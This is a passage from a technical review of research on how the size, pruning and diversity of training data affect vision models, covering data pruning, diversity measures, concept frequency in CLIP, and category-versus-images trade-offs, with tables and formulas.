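| Self-supervised clustering | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |

About 20% of the images could be removed without a clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy varied by about half a point either way when the same model was trained repeatedly, which is more than the gap between 90.8 and the clustering method's 90.5. Every method lost accuracy when only 60% of the images were kept. Discarding a fifth of ImageNet at random also lowered accuracy by only one point, so even the best ranking could gain little over random selection. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because its makers had already filtered out uninformative images.

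The researchers devised the clustering score themselves, and it is the most relevant score for large web collections because it needs no labels. A network pre-trained without labels converts each image to features, and an algorithm sorts the features into 1,000 clusters. Images close to the centre of a cluster count as easy, and those far from any centre as hard. Using about ten times as many clusters, or a tenth as many, made little difference. The easiest images under this score were often near copies of one another, while the hardest were unusual images, so keeping the hard ones increases diversity, which the perceptron theory does not require.

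With all the rankings, strict selection almost emptied some categories, because some contain mostly easy images and others mostly hard ones. Sorscher and colleagues therefore set a minimum for every category of half the images it would have had if all categories had shrunk equally. If they kept 60% of ImageNet, for example, a category of 1,280 images would retain at least 384. Results were worse without this minimum, so part of the success of selection by difficulty depended on a separate rule that preserved variety.

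They also tested selection in transfer learning. Networks pre-trained on half of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10 matched or beat a network pre-trained on all of ImageNet. This is a lenient test, since CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and 50,000 images for fine-tuning. In another experiment, fine-tuning a transformer pre-trained on a much larger version of ImageNet worked as well with a chosen tenth of CIFAR-10 as with the full dataset.

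It is less clear how much computation selection saves. One appendix of the paper describes the ImageNet scaling runs as using the same number of training steps, which would mean no saving, while another describes the ImageNet experiments as using the same number of passes through the data. In a direct test with 80% of ImageNet, accuracy was 90.2% with the same number of passes as for the full set, which takes 20% fewer steps, and 90.5% when 40% of the missing steps were restored. Further training added almost nothing. The 90.5% result took 12% fewer steps than training on the full set, not counting the computation needed to rank the images.

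### Wrong labels and very small selections

The perceptron theory assumes that every label is correct. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended it by using one set of weights to label the training data, another to rank the examples, and a third to define the truth. They proved that when data is plentiful and both the labels and the ranking are nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error for a given fraction kept. If the ranking is nearly perfect but the labels are poor, keeping the easiest examples is best, because slightly wrong labelling weights mainly mislabel examples near the boundary, where the hard examples are.

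Dohmatob and colleagues also compared training on selected examples with training on the whole dataset, which is harder to beat than a random subset of the same size. Their simulations covered small and large datasets, each with good and poor labels. Training on the whole dataset gave the lowest error in every case except the large dataset with good labels, where selecting hard examples did better.

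They found a similar switch on ImageNet, using a network both to label the images and to rank them. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the network had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. A network trained on more images also labels more accurately, so the switch may reflect the quality of the labels more than the amount of data.

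Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, raised a more general objection that applies to every method that scores each example and keeps the best-scoring fraction $r$. As the pool grows, any such method becomes a fixed filter that keeps every example in one region of the data and discards the rest. Even an unlimited pool then provides no evidence about the excluded region, which grows as $r$ shrinks. Random selection avoids this problem because it still covers all of the data.

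For problems with two categories, Ayed and Hayou proved that if the score depends on the labels and the network is large enough, there is a value of $r$ below which selection does worse than random choice, however large the pool. They also proved, under weaker conditions on the network, that for any score there is some dataset on which it fails in this way. They did not derive this value of $r$. The figure of about 30% comes from experiments, including their own with three scoring methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). Below 30%, the methods were generally worse than random selection, though one nearly matched it when choosing images after a single pass of training.

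One of their simulations shows how selection can make a model learn the wrong rule. They gave examples random labels, with a different label more likely on each side of a boundary, and kept the examples on which the true model had the largest error. Far from the boundary, these were the few examples that got the unlikely label. When they kept 20% of the examples, the two labels had largely swapped sides, and a model trained on the selection learned this reversed pattern.

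This explains much of the disagreement with Sorscher and colleagues. In their perceptron problem the labels have no randomness, so hard examples are always near the boundary. Ayed and Hayou also found that selection could beat the power law on a dataset of this kind. But selecting small fractions worked poorly on a dataset with a more complicated boundary, and on another that also had noise. The two sets of ImageNet and CIFAR results are mostly compatible, because the ImageNet comparison never kept less than 60% of the data. The successful fine-tuning on a tenth of CIFAR-10 is an exception, but that network had already learned most of what it needed from other images.

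Ayed and Hayou proposed correcting the distortion by filling part of the selection with random examples from the rejected data and giving them more weight in training. If a curator keeps 20% of the data and picks a tenth of that at random, each random example counts 41 times as much as a chosen one. The distortion then disappears as the pool grows. In the simulation with random labels, the corrected method needed between a third and a half as much data as random selection when it kept a moderate fraction, but random selection was still better when only 10% was kept. On the CIFAR datasets, the correction consistently helped with small fractions, and with a well-chosen share of random images it beat random selection, though not always by a significant margin.

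### Varied categories in pre-training

Most of these results concern a single task, not transfer. In *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, Zhao, Chen and Du (2023) defined diversity precisely and proved a theorem about when transfer works. They wrote it for language models that predict missing words, where each possible word is a category, but the mathematics applies to any classifier.

In their setup, a network turns each input into $r$ features, and a final linear layer predicts one of $k$ categories from them. This layer has $r$ weights for each category, which form a column of a matrix $A$. The diversity $\tilde\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $AA^\top$, which measures how well the categories cover the least-covered direction among the features. If all the categories were breeds of dog, their weights might point in only a few directions, and $\tilde\nu$ would be close to zero.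 Pre-training would then do little to make the network learn the features that separate boats from bridges.

The theorem has three main assumptions. A single set of features must be ideal for both pre-training and the downstream task. The labels must follow a standard statistical model, in which their probabilities depend on weighted sums of the features. $\tilde\nu$ must also be greater than zero, which means the categories must cover every direction.

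Under these assumptions, with $n$ pre-training examples and $m$ downstream examples, the error beyond the best possible is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\tilde\nu\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

Without pre-training, the bound is also of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, but with a much larger constant, because the whole network, not just a final layer, has to be learned from the $m$ examples. Zhao and colleagues give exact rates for features that are linear combinations of $d$ input numbers. If the categories are well spread, the bound is about $\sqrt{dr^2/n} + \sqrt{r/m}$ with pre-training and $\sqrt{d/m}$ without. For $d = 1{,}000$, $r = 10$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10$ million, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.2 with pre-training and 1 without.

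Adding categories helps only if $\tilde\nu$ grows with them, because the full bound also contains factors of $k$ that raise it. This growth requires the new categories to point in sufficiently different directions. The theorem does not determine how to divide a fixed number of images between more categories and more images per category, which only experiments can settle.

The requirement to cover every direction is hard to meet in vision. ResNet-50, which Sorscher and colleagues trained on ImageNet, produces 2,048 features, and 1,000 categories cannot cover 2,048 directions. So $\tilde\nu$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, yet ImageNet pre-training works. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for useful pre-training but not necessary. The theorem also measures the variety of the labels, not the pictures, so it does not apply directly to self-supervised models. Where it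 does apply, diversity reduces the error at every dataset size but leaves the exponent of $n$ at one half.

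## Correlations between measured diversity and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues' measure of diversity depends on the weights of an ideal final layer, which researchers do not have for a real dataset. To check whether more diverse datasets give more accurate models, researchers need a score they can calculate for many datasets and compare with accuracy.

### A fingerprint for each batch

One such score is the *diversity coefficient*, which Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, introduced. It relies on Task2Vec, an earlier method that turns a batch of labelled images into a list of numbers. A program takes a fixed network, called the probe, and trains only its final layer to classify the batch. It then measures how sensitive the output is to each weight $w_j$:

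$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image from the batch, $y$ is a category drawn at random from the probe's own predictions, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the probe assigns to that category. The values $F_{jj}$ form the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix* and together make up the batch's fingerprint. A large value means that a small change in the corresponding weight would noticeably alter the predictions for these images. Predictions for two batches of dog photographs should depend on much the same weights, while predictions for a batch of handwritten letters should depend on others.

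The coefficient is the mean *cosine distance* between fingerprints, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a probe with three weights gives the fingerprints $(3,4,0)$ and $(4,3,0)$ for two batches of dogs and $(0,3,4)$ for a batch of letters. The cosine is 0.96 between the two dog batches, 0.48 between the first dog batch and the letters, and 0.36 between the second dog batch and the letters. The distances are therefore 0.04, 0.52 and 0.64, so the coefficient is 0.40. Replacing the letters with a copy of the second dog batch would lower it to about 0.03.

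Real datasets score much lower than 0.40. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* reports 0.117 for mini-ImageNet, a small benchmark taken from ImageNet, and 0.100 for CIFAR-FS, a set of small everyday photographs. Each figure is an average over 124,750 pairs of batches.

Measured diversity depends on the probe, the network used to measure it. In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) used two probes pre-trained on ImageNet, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The larger probe gave lower scores throughout and changed some rankings. For example, a mixture of aircraft, flowers, textures and handwritten characters scored higher than another mixture with the smaller probe (0.186 against 0.174) but lower with the larger one (0.146 against 0.154).

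### Counting effective images

An average distance is also hard to interpret. If a dataset consists of equal groups, with identical images within each group and nothing in common between groups, the average distance between two images drawn at random is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, criticise average distances for responding less and less as diversity grows. Their score, which Barseghyan and colleagues use, would be 2, 4 and 8 for these datasets.

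To calculate it, one fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair of items, where each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1 and show how the collection is spread over independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

Using the cosines from the three batches above as similarities gives eigenvalues of 0.748, 0.242 and 0.010 and a score of 1.84. The two dog batches together count as little more than one batch. Copying every item makes a dataset larger but leaves its score unchanged.

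How much weight to give rare items is a choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to a family of scores with an adjustable order. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and high orders to duplicates. The same three batches score about 2.7 at order 0.1 and 1.3 at infinite order.

Miranda and colleagues object that the Vendi score takes the similarities as given, when finding a good representation of the data is arguably the hardest part. Their coefficient shares this limitation, so the objection is little reason to prefer it. A Vendi score could use similarities computed from Task2Vec fingerprints, and both measures would then depend on which differences an ImageNet-trained network detects.

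### Twelve small datasets

Selva and colleagues compared the diversity coefficient with test accuracy on twelve small image datasets. They trained networks in five configurations, using ordinary supervised pre-training and *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. The coefficient was 0.106 for CIFAR-FS and 0.159 for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

The meta-learning method, MAML, trains on many small tasks, each with a few categories and a few examples per category. For each task, it adapts a copy of the network with a few training steps, tests the copy on other images from the same task, and changes the original weights to reduce the copy's error. The configurations included MAML with different numbers of adaptation steps.

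Accuracy rose with diversity in all five configurations, with linear fits giving $R^2$ values of 0.15 to 0.42. This is weak evidence even before considering other explanations. With twelve points, $R^2$ must exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the correlations at the lower end of the range could easily be due to chance.

Selva and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the number of images, but reply that the coefficient does not depend on dataset size. That answers the worry that a large dataset would automatically get a high score. Size could still have affected the correlation, however, because the more diverse datasets may also have been larger, and the extra images could have raised accuracy.

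A more serious problem is that each network may have been tested on new categories from its own training dataset, in which case the twelve accuracies come from twelve different tests. Selva and colleagues do not state outright whether this was the case, but the 2023 study by Miranda and colleagues, which shares an author and most of the datasets, suggests that it was. It lists a separate accuracy for each dataset and treats testing across datasets as out of scope. Ordinary pre-training scored 99% on Omniglot and 44% on FC100, another set of small photographs. Recognising a handwritten character is easier than recognising an object in a tiny photograph, so the gap may have nothing to do with how varied the training images were.

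Across the 20 vision datasets in that study, diversity accounts for about 21% of the variation in the pre-trained networks' accuracy, which is within Selva and colleagues' range. Excluding Omniglot and FC100 lowers this to about 10%.

Miranda and colleagues built most of their highly diverse datasets by combining smaller ones, and all seven of these mixtures contain Omniglot. Adding Omniglot raises a mixture's diversity and also makes its test tasks easier on average. This would produce a correlation between diversity and accuracy even if a network learned nothing extra from the variety. Comparing the accuracy after training on a mixture with the average accuracy after training on each part separately can show whether the network did learn something extra. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the mixtures.

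| Mixture | Diversity coefficient | Average of separate scores | Score after training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, Omniglot | 0.188 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Aircraft, flowers, textures, Omniglot | 0.186 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-FS, aircraft, abstract art, Omniglot | 0.173 | 76.9 | 71.1 |
| Flowers, aircraft | 0.141 | 76.0 | 72.7 |

The same holds for all nine mixtures in the study, each of which scored between 0.4 and 8.4 points below the average of its parts. The comparison assumes that the test tasks came equally from each part, and a network with only 1.4 million parameters may have been too small to benefit from a mixture. But the results show no sign that the extra variety improved what the networks learned.

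At least one of the twelve coefficients also looks wrong. Selva and colleagues give 0.119 for the mixture of mini-ImageNet and Omniglot, while Miranda and colleagues give 0.188 for the mixture and 0.119 for mini-ImageNet alone. A balanced mixture of photographs and handwriting should have a higher coefficient than mini-ImageNet alone, because many of its pairs contain one batch of each.

The earlier papers mainly examined whether diversity determines which training method is better. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* compared MAML with ordinary transfer under equal conditions and concluded that they perform equally well when diversity is low. In the 2023 study, pre-training did slightly better on average for the less diverse datasets, and MAML did slightly better for the more diverse ones. Both differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results for individual datasets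 varied far more. Even a large difference would have shown only that one method handles varied data better, not that varied data makes a model more accurate.

### Changing the training tasks but not the test

In *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2023) trained six meta-learning models on tasks drawn in eight ways from the same datasets. They always drew the test tasks in the same way so that the results could be compared. They measured diversity as the volume spanned by the features of the chosen categories, which is larger when the features point in more varied directions. On Omniglot, the methods' diversity scores ranged from 0 to nearly 13, with ordinary random selection set to 1.

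Increasing diversity beyond that of random selection did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Some low-diversity methods did as well as random selection, including one that repeated a single task within each batch but changed the task between batches.

This is better evidence than a correlation across datasets, and it supports the opposite conclusion, though it is narrower than it first appears. A model that gets a new task in every batch is still trained on many categories overall, even though this method scores about zero on the diversity measure. The high-diversity methods changed only which categories appeared together and how often, and added no kinds of image that the dataset lacked. The results are therefore stronger evidence against carefully spacing out training tasks than against using a varied dataset.

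### How often a concept appears

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared concepts within a dataset rather than whole datasets, so all the concepts in each comparison shared the same model, training run and total number of images.

The study used 4,029 concepts from 27 downstream tests. Most were category names, such as "tench" (a fish), or nouns from captions. For each concept, it counted the image-caption pairs in the training data in which the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. Counting captions alone would have been unreliable, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had none of the listed concepts in common. The study covered five training datasets, ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

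Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, much as detection scores rose with dataset size in Sun and colleagues' experiment. If $f$ is the number of matching pairs for a concept, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} f ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in $f$. The next table gives average zero-shot accuracy, in percent, for one CLIP architecture with 150 million parameters. The number in each dataset's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs.

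| Training dataset | No matching pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

When a concept appears ten times as often in the training data, accuracy on it is about 9 points higher for models trained on CC-3M and 6 points higher for those trained on LAION-400M. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP succeeds on supposedly unfamiliar tasks largely because it trained on the tested concepts, and that steady improvement on a concept takes exponentially more examples of it.

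The columns of the table complicate this conclusion. Concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs scored 27% after training on CC-3M and 61% after training on LAION-400M. The two groups contain different concepts, since a concept with a few hundred pairs in CC-3M would normally have far more in LAION-400M. The LAION-400M group should therefore contain rarer concepts, and if rare concepts are harder, the table understates the benefit of the larger dataset. A likely explanation is that images of other things also help, so that a model that has learned hundreds of bird species and the words for their markings needs few pictures of another species.

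The first column supports this, because the LAION model was correct about half the time on concepts with no matching pairs. Some of that success probably comes from pairs that the count missed, so Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main analysis.

They also tested whether frequent concepts score well because the training data contains near copies of the test images. They used a model trained on a set of 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to test images. Accuracy fell considerably, but frequency still predicted it. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts. It flattened or dipped only among some of the most frequent concepts, many of which have ambiguous names, such as "watch" or "bear".

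### Rare concepts

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new photographs of 290 concepts that are scarce in LAION-400M. The median concept in this set, called *Let It Wag!*, has about 98 matching image-text pairs in LAION-400M. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored lower on *Let It Wag!* than on ImageNet, by 12 to 37 points. The gap tended to be smaller for the strongest models, and the best of them scored 71.9% on the rare concepts and 83.4% on ImageNet.

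Parashar and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time, using concept counts from only the captions of a LAION dataset with 2 billion image-text pairs. They applied these counts even to models trained on other data. This worked because, as Udandarao and colleagues found, concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the four datasets they compared, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. Concepts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in the others, so collecting more web data at random makes a dataset larger without making it much more balanced.

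If frequency itself raises accuracy, balancing a dataset takes far fewer new pairs than enlarging it, because accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency. In LAION-400M, accuracy on a concept rises 6 points for each tenfold increase in its frequency. Enlarging the whole dataset tenfold would take 3.6 billion more pairs and add about 6 points for every concept. For a concept with 100 pairs, adding 900 well-chosen pairs would have the same effect. Halving the number of pairs for a common concept would lower its accuracy by only about 2 points, so a curator could make room for the rare concepts without increasing the total. The difficulty is finding the 900 pairs, which may require searching a much larger pool.

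The scores on *Let It Wag!* fit this reasoning. With the architecture from the table above, a model trained on MetaCLIP-400M, whose concepts were deliberately rebalanced, scored 46.5% on the rare concepts, compared with 39.1% for LAION-400M and 44.2% for the LAION dataset with 2 billion pairs. On ImageNet, the three models scored 70.8%, 67.0% and 70.2%. The model trained on the balanced dataset therefore did slightly better than the one trained on about five times as many pairs, although their training runs may differ in other ways.

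Whether frequency is the cause is uncertain, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. *Let It Wag!* includes several species of warbler and closely related models of airliner, which are hard to tell apart however many photographs a model has trained on. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of images of a concept, keep the total fixed, and retrain the model.

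## Experiments that vary diversity with the number of images fixed

The most direct test of diversity is to train the same kind of network for the same length of time on equally large sets of images, some more varied than others. Hammoud and colleagues' measure of diversity, the share of the training budget that goes to new images, stays constant in such a comparison, so any difference in accuracy must come from the content of the images or their labels. Most studies of this kind measure diversity by counting categories or sources. Ramanujan and colleagues used a similar design to study robustness to unfamiliar images.

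### More categories or more images of each

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros ran an early version of this test. They trained AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, on ImageNet subsets of 500,000, 250,000 and 125,000 images. At each size, one subset covered all 1,000 categories with fewer images of each, and the other covered fewer categories with 1,000 images of each. They then fine-tuned the networks to detect 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC benchmark and to classify 397 kinds of scene in the SUN dataset.

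| Total images | Categories | Images per category | Object detection score | Scene accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 250,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| 250,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| 125,000 | 125 | 1,000 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| 125,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 49.8 | 42.3 |

The number of images mattered much more than the number of categories. Going from 125,000 to 500,000 images raised scores by 6.5 to 8.4 points, while using eight times as many categories with 125,000 images changed them by less than a point. For comparison, pre-training on all of ImageNet gave scores of 58.3 and 52.2, and no pre-training gave 41.3 and 35.7.

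Huh and colleagues conclude that fewer categories with more images of each work very slightly better for detection. That conclusion depends mostly on the 2.3-point gap at 250,000 images, which may come from an error. The table gives a detection score of 52.5 for 1,000 categories with 250 images each, but elsewhere the paper reports 54.6. With the higher figure, the gap is only 0.2 points.

### Finding the best balance

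Two extreme ways of dividing images into categories can perform equally well even when a split between them would perform better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested many more splits of the same number of images in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*. They call the number of categories, $K$, inter-class diversity, and the number of images per category, $n$, intra-class diversity. The total is $N = K \times n$, so with $N$ fixed, raising $K$ lowers $n$.

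In one study, researchers drew random ImageNet subsets of 1,000 to 100,000 images with 2 to 1,000 categories and trained an 18-layer network on each for 100 passes. They then trained a linear classifier for each of six downstream tasks. For a given number of images, the error was usually lowest at an intermediate number of categories. With 50,000 images, the best number of categories they tried was between 100 and 500, depending on the task. They found the same pattern with a vision transformer and with pre-training on Places365, a large set of scene photographs.

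To explain the pattern, Zhang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the downstream error:

$$U = \frac{A}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}} + D .$$

The constants $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ depend on the source of the images and on the downstream task, but not on $K$, $n$ or $N$. The first term is large when each category has few images, and the second when there are few categories. Substituting $n = N/K$ and finding the minimum gives

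$$K^* = \frac{B}{A}\sqrt{N}, \qquad n^* = \frac{A}{B}\sqrt{N}, \qquad \frac{K^*}{n^*} = \frac{B^2}{A^2} .$$

The best ratio of categories to images per category therefore does not depend on the size of the dataset. For example, if 200 categories of 250 images each are best for a dataset of 50,000 images, then 400 categories of 500 images each are best for a dataset of 200,000.

If $K$ is $k$ times its best value, the sum of the formula's first two terms is $(\sqrt{k} + 1/\sqrt{k})/2$ times its minimum. The sum is 6% above the minimum when $K$ is twice or half its best value, and 34% above it when $K$ is five times too high or too low, so a rough estimate of the best $K$ is good enough. In the experiments, pre-training on 50,000 images with 168, 200 or 293 categories gave errors within 0.3 points of one another on aircraft recognition.

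Because the ratio should be constant, researchers can estimate it on a small dataset and use it to design a larger one. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best ratio from training sets of 5,000 images with 10, 50 and 200 categories, then used it to choose the number of categories for 50,000 images. The table compares the results with those for ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories.

| Downstream task | Predicted best number of categories | Error with 1,000 categories (%) | Error with predicted number (%) |
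|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 190 | 29.2 | 26.3 |
| Aircraft | 168 | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Flowers | 296 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 163 | 57.5 | 53.0 |
| Human actions | 134 | 62.5 | 57.3 |
| Dog breeds | 158 | 65.0 | 60.2 |

The average improvement was 3.4 points at 50,000 images and 1.8 points at 100,000. The improvement should keep shrinking as the dataset grows, because the best number of categories gets closer to 1,000. Extending the rule to all 1.28 million images gives a best number of categories between about 680 and 1,500, depending on the task, so ImageNet's 1,000 categories are a reasonable choice at its full size.

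The rule also helps explain why Huh and colleagues found a near-tie. They compared two subsets of 125,000 images, one with a ratio of categories to images per category of 0.125 and the other with a ratio of 8. The best ratios in the table above range from 0.36 to 1.75, so the two subsets probably lay on opposite sides of the optimum. An intermediate split might have done better than both.

The experiments support a constant ratio more than the theorem does. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula separately at 50,000 and 100,000 images, the best number of categories grew by a factor of 1.27 to 1.63, compared with a predicted $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and its trade-off depends on what looks like a loose step. The proof obtains the term $A/\sqrt{n}$ by treating one image from every category as a single observation, which leaves $n$ observations instead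 of $N$. Counting each image separately would probably give $A/\sqrt{N}$, and the limit would then always fall as $K$ rose.

### Varied labels or varied pictures

Adding categories to a supervised dataset changes both the images and the labels. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the same images and changing only how finely the labels divide them.

Huh and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and merged related ImageNet categories, for example combining several breeds into "dog". Reducing the 1,000 categories to 486 lowered the detection score by 1.7 points and scene accuracy by 0.8, but raised the score for recognising human actions by 0.6. With only 127 broad categories, detection fell by 2.8 points and scene accuracy by 3.5. Networks trained on these broad categories could still tell apart many of the finer ones, with nearest-neighbour accuracy only about 15% below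 that of a network trained on the fine labels.

Zhang and colleagues made the opposite change, using a clustering algorithm to divide a fixed set of images into more and more groups and training networks to predict each image's group. Error tended to fall as the number of groups rose, with no sign that an intermediate number was best. Using finer labels did not reduce the number of images, so there was no trade-off between the two.

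Part of the benefit of more categories can therefore come from more detailed labels rather than more varied images. Self-supervised learning avoids this complication because it uses no labels.

### Self-supervised learning with more categories

Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) used a self-supervised method called SimCLR in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* Like DINO, SimCLR trains the network to give similar features to two altered views of each image, but it also trains the network to give different features to the other images in the same batch of 4,096, which is called *contrastive learning*.

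In one experiment, they drew 100,000 ImageNet images from 200, 500 or 1,000 categories, using the labels only to select the images. They then trained linear classifiers on three tasks: ImageNet itself, plant and animal species from iNat21, and scenes from Places365. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Categories | Images per category | ImageNet | Species | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 50.9 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
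| 500 | 200 | 53.1 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 52.2 | 29.0 | 42.9 |

A moderate number of categories was best for ImageNet, but as the number grew, scene accuracy kept rising and species accuracy kept falling. Cole and colleagues suggest that a less varied training set may make the network learn finer details, which help to distinguish similar species but matter less for scenes. They advise caution, since this was a small experiment on one dataset.

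### Mixing sources

Images from different datasets usually differ more than images from different ImageNet categories. In a second experiment, Cole and colleagues built training sets of 500,000 images, taken either from one source or equally from two. The next table groups their results by the share of training images that came from the same source as the test images. If the share was half, the table gives two scores, one for each source that could supply the other half. If it was zero, the training set was an equal mixture of the two other sources.

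| Training images from the test's own source | Species (%) | ImageNet (%) | Scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47.7 | 62.9 | 49.9 |
| Half | 44.4 and 42.8 | 59.7 and 59.6 | 49.0 and 48.3 |
| None | 33.4 | 53.1 | 46.7 |

The uniform set was always best, even against a much larger mixture. Training on a million images drawn equally from the three sources and a collection of satellite images gave 41.0% on species, 57.4% on ImageNet and 48.2% on scenes, while training on 250,000 images from the test's own source gave 45.1%, 60.8% and 48.5%. The mixture also contained 250,000 images from that source, and its training run was four times as long.

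Cole and colleagues propose that varied images make the matching task too easy. If a batch contains a beetle, a kitchen and a satellite view of farmland, the network can match the two views of the beetle by colour and general texture. If the whole batch consists of beetles, the network has to learn what distinguishes one beetle from another. They call this a "diversity-difficulty trade-off" and say it needs more investigation. One test would be to keep the same mixture of sources but fill each batch from only one of them. Each batch would then be as hard as one from a uniform set, but the model would still train on all the sources.

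A simpler explanation is that the mixed sets contained fewer relevant images. The uniform sets in this comparison always came from the same source as the test, so Cole and colleagues varied relevance along with diversity. The table supports this explanation, because accuracy fell as the share of images from the test's source fell. The explanation is incomplete, though, because adding other images to a fixed 250,000 relevant ones also lowered accuracy, by only 0.3 points for scenes but by 3.4 for ImageNet and 4.1 for species.

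Mixing looks better if the model has to handle several kinds of image. Models scored 0.9 to 4.9 points lower on a source's test when that source made up half of the mixture than when they were trained on it alone, but 3.2 to 14.3 points lower when it was left out. A mixture of 250,000 ImageNet images and 250,000 species images averaged 50.3% across the three tests, about the same as the best single-source set, which averaged 50.1% with twice as many images (a million from ImageNet).

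Huh and colleagues had found a similar effect of relevance within ImageNet. They divided the categories into two groups, trained one network on one group and another on both, and tested both networks on the first group. When they divided the categories at random, adding the second group improved accuracy, probably because closely related categories, such as two breeds of dog, often ended up in different groups. When they separated living things from mostly inanimate objects, adding the second group lowered accuracy if they retrained only the final layer. After much longer training of all the layers, adding the living things improved accuracy on the inanimate group, but adding the inanimate group still didn't improve accuracy on the living things.

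### Choosing among web sources

In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on image-text pairs from larger and less tidy sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and general web pages. They often used random subsets of 2.7 million pairs to keep the size equal. They fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, from recognising pets to identifying diseased cassava leaves.

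The source mattered most when there were only a few labelled images per category for fine-tuning. Shutterstock was consistently among the better sources and Wikipedia gave the worst results, while the order of the others varied by task. With all the labelled data, the differences mostly disappeared, and even a poor source provided most of the benefit of pre-training. Average accuracy was 82.4% with the best source for each task, 79.5% with the worst, and 65.7% without pre-training.

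Huh and colleagues may also have found such small differences because they fine-tuned their networks extensively, which can hide weaknesses in the pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues and Cole and colleagues, by contrast, trained only a linear classifier. Huh and colleagues themselves suggested that tests with little or no fine-tuning might be more revealing.

Entezari and colleagues also report that pre-training on LAION matched supervised pre-training on ImageNet only on some tasks, and only with about 2,000 times as much data. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of diversity. LAION covers far more kinds of image than ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but it has captions from web pages, while ImageNet has carefully checked labels, and the two models learned by different methods. The result is better evidence for the value of clean labels than for the value of varied images.

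### Vision for robots

A robot picking up a cup needs to recognise it, locate it and decide how to move. Recording robots at work is slow and expensive, so developers usually pre-train the vision network on other images and then adapt it with a few dozen demonstrations. Few of the available images closely resemble what the robot's camera records, so it is less obvious which to train on than in ordinary image classification.

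In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) repeated one of Huh and colleagues' comparisons, this time testing the networks on a robot arm. They pre-trained one network on 500 ImageNet categories with 1,000 images each and another on 1,000 categories with 500 images each. Both were trained as *masked autoencoders*, which learn to reconstruct images with three quarters of each image hidden. They then adapted each network to three tasks, using 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

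| Task | 500 categories | 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 70 | 70 |
| Pouring almonds into a bowl | 16 | 32 |
| Putting an object in a toaster | 25 | 32 |

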